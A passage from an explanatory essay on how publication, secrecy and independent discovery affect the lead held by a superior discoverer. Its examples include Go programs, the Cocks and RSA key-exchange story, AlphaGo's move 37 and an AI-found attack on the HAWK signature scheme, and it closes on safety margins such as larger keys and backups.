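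Publication and good teaching reduce c. If everyone gets the same finder, the lead disappears, because anyone can then make the next discovery. Roughly this happened among Go players when free programs appeared, although a program still beats any player who plays without one. By contrast, when OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, it kept the model that wrote them. Other mathematicians could use all the results, but only OpenAI could use the model to produce more.

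Secrecy makes c larger only until someone else finds the same thing. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The agency did not reveal his work until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found the same method and published it by 1978. The secret lasted only a few years because other people of similar ability were working on related problems. Independent discovery would not be a threat to a finder who was 200 bits ahead of everyone else.

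Using some discoveries also reveals them to others. Everyone watching could see move 37 as soon as AlphaGo played it, but an attacker who can break a code can read messages for years without anyone noticing.

A better finder's most worrying advantage is that opponents can't prepare specifically for something they haven't thought of. If Anthropic had kept Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme to itself and HAWK had gone into use, its users would have chosen keys only strong enough to resist the attacks they knew about. They could have understood the new attack once someone explained it, but in a conflict the explanation might come too late.

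People can still protect themselves against some attacks they haven't imagined. A user who needed 128 bits of strength and chose a 256-bit key would have been safe from the attack on HAWK, which halves the key's strength. Backups and spare systems of a different design offer similar protection. But such precautions cost money, and nobody can tell in advance how large a margin is enough.
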